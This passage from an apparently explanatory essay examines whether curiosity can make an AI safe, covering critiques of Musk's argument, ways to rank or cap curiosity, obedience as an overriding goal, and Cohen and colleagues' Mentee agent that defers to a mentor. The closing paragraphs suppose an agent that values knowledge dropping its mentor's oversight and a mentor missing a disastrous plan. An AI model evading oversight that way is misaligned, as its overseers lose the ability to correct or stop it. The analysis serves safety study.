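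This defense gives a curious agent a good reason not to destroy humanity hastily, but much less reason to treat everyone well. The agent could keep detailed records of most people and leave one valley undisturbed for comparison. Its interest would also tend to fall as it learned, just as each toss of a coin tends to reveal less about the coin than the one before. People are far more complicated than coins, though, and keep doing new things. The agent would give up little by sparing Earth, but that would matter only as long as it expected to learn more from Earth than from whatever it could build there instead.

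A stronger answer to the critics is that curiosity doesn't have to be the only goal. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable aim for an AI and objects only to making it the whole safety plan. An AI that cared about people, or obeyed them, could also be curious. This answer keeps curiosity but gives up Musk's argument, since something other than curiosity would be protecting people. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which criticizes a central argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes developers controlling both what AIs want and what options they have. Curiosity would then not have to be safe in an AI with unlimited options, because developers would limit what the AI could do to satisfy it.

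### Holding curiosity in check

The simplest restraint is to shrink the curiosity bonus over time, as Alet and colleagues' best program did. This suits a tool that needs curiosity only while it learns. But it leaves the agent most curious when it knows least about what is dangerous. A bonus that fades but never disappears may also still lead to an unlimited number of risky trials, as in the 1/t example. And if the agent has come to value discovery itself, it may stay curious after the bonus has gone.

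Developers could instead rank curiosity below other aims. An agent might have to choose between a harmless plan that should yield 2 bits of information and a plan that should yield 1,000 bits but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone. If the agent adds its aims together, by subtracting a penalty for each expected death from the information it gains, it will pick the harmless plan only if the penalty is worth more than 998 million bits. A telescope or a laboratory could yield far more than 1,000 bits, so no fixed penalty is certain to be large enough. An agent that compares the danger first, and considers information only to break ties, will choose the harmless plan however much information the other would yield.

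Strict ranking would leave curiosity with almost no influence, because curiosity would only break ties and almost any two actions differ slightly in risk. A designer could tell the agent to treat all risks below one in a million as equal, but small risks add up. An agent that takes a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone a million times has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one death. The agent would therefore need a limit on its total risk as well. It would also need a reliable measure of harm to people, which is as hard to write as a reward for a friend's wellbeing.

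Alexander in effect proposes ranking obedience above curiosity. If Musk built an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be as curious as possible and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. He could not reverse a decision to make curiosity the AI's final goal. An AI that followed orders would also let developers find and fix mistakes in weaker systems first. The approach protects people only if the AI obeys and the person giving the orders notices the problem in time.

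Another approach is to forbid unsafe actions. Cohen and colleagues list several versions from earlier research:

- The agent takes only actions that will probably let it return to its current state.
- It visits only states similar to those it already knows.
- It plans for the worst outcome it considers plausible.
- It explores in a simulation first, as developers do with self-driving cars.

All of these sacrifice some discovery for safety, and each has gaps. A robot can walk back to the room it came from, but an agent that has frightened a child can't restore the child's earlier state of mind. Two chemicals can look similar and differ greatly in how poisonous they are. A simulation contains only the dangers its makers thought of or that follow from the laws they programmed.

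An agent can also make up for what it doesn't know by asking someone who knows more. Cohen and colleagues designed an idealized agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. The more it expects to learn from watching its mentor, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions. When it acts for itself, it does whatever it believes will bring the most reward. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of its asking for help falls to zero. That probability falls because Mentee can only gain a limited amount of information, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot.

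They tested a practical version on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave rewards, and others were traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves. Those three all kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor on only about 7 percent of steps.

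Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's, but Cohen and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees its overall safety. It could destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly assumed that a new situation was like an old one. Mentee uses expected information gain to decide when to ask for help and otherwise pursues reward, so it isn't curious in the strongest sense. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake might find that a cautious mentor got in its way, which would give it a reason to stop asking for help.

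The mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the mentor can recognize the danger, since it interferes less with an agent that is doing well. But they point out that a mentor might never carry out a complicated, disastrous plan, simply because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when the agent proposes it. This is most likely when the agent understands the experiment better than the mentor does.
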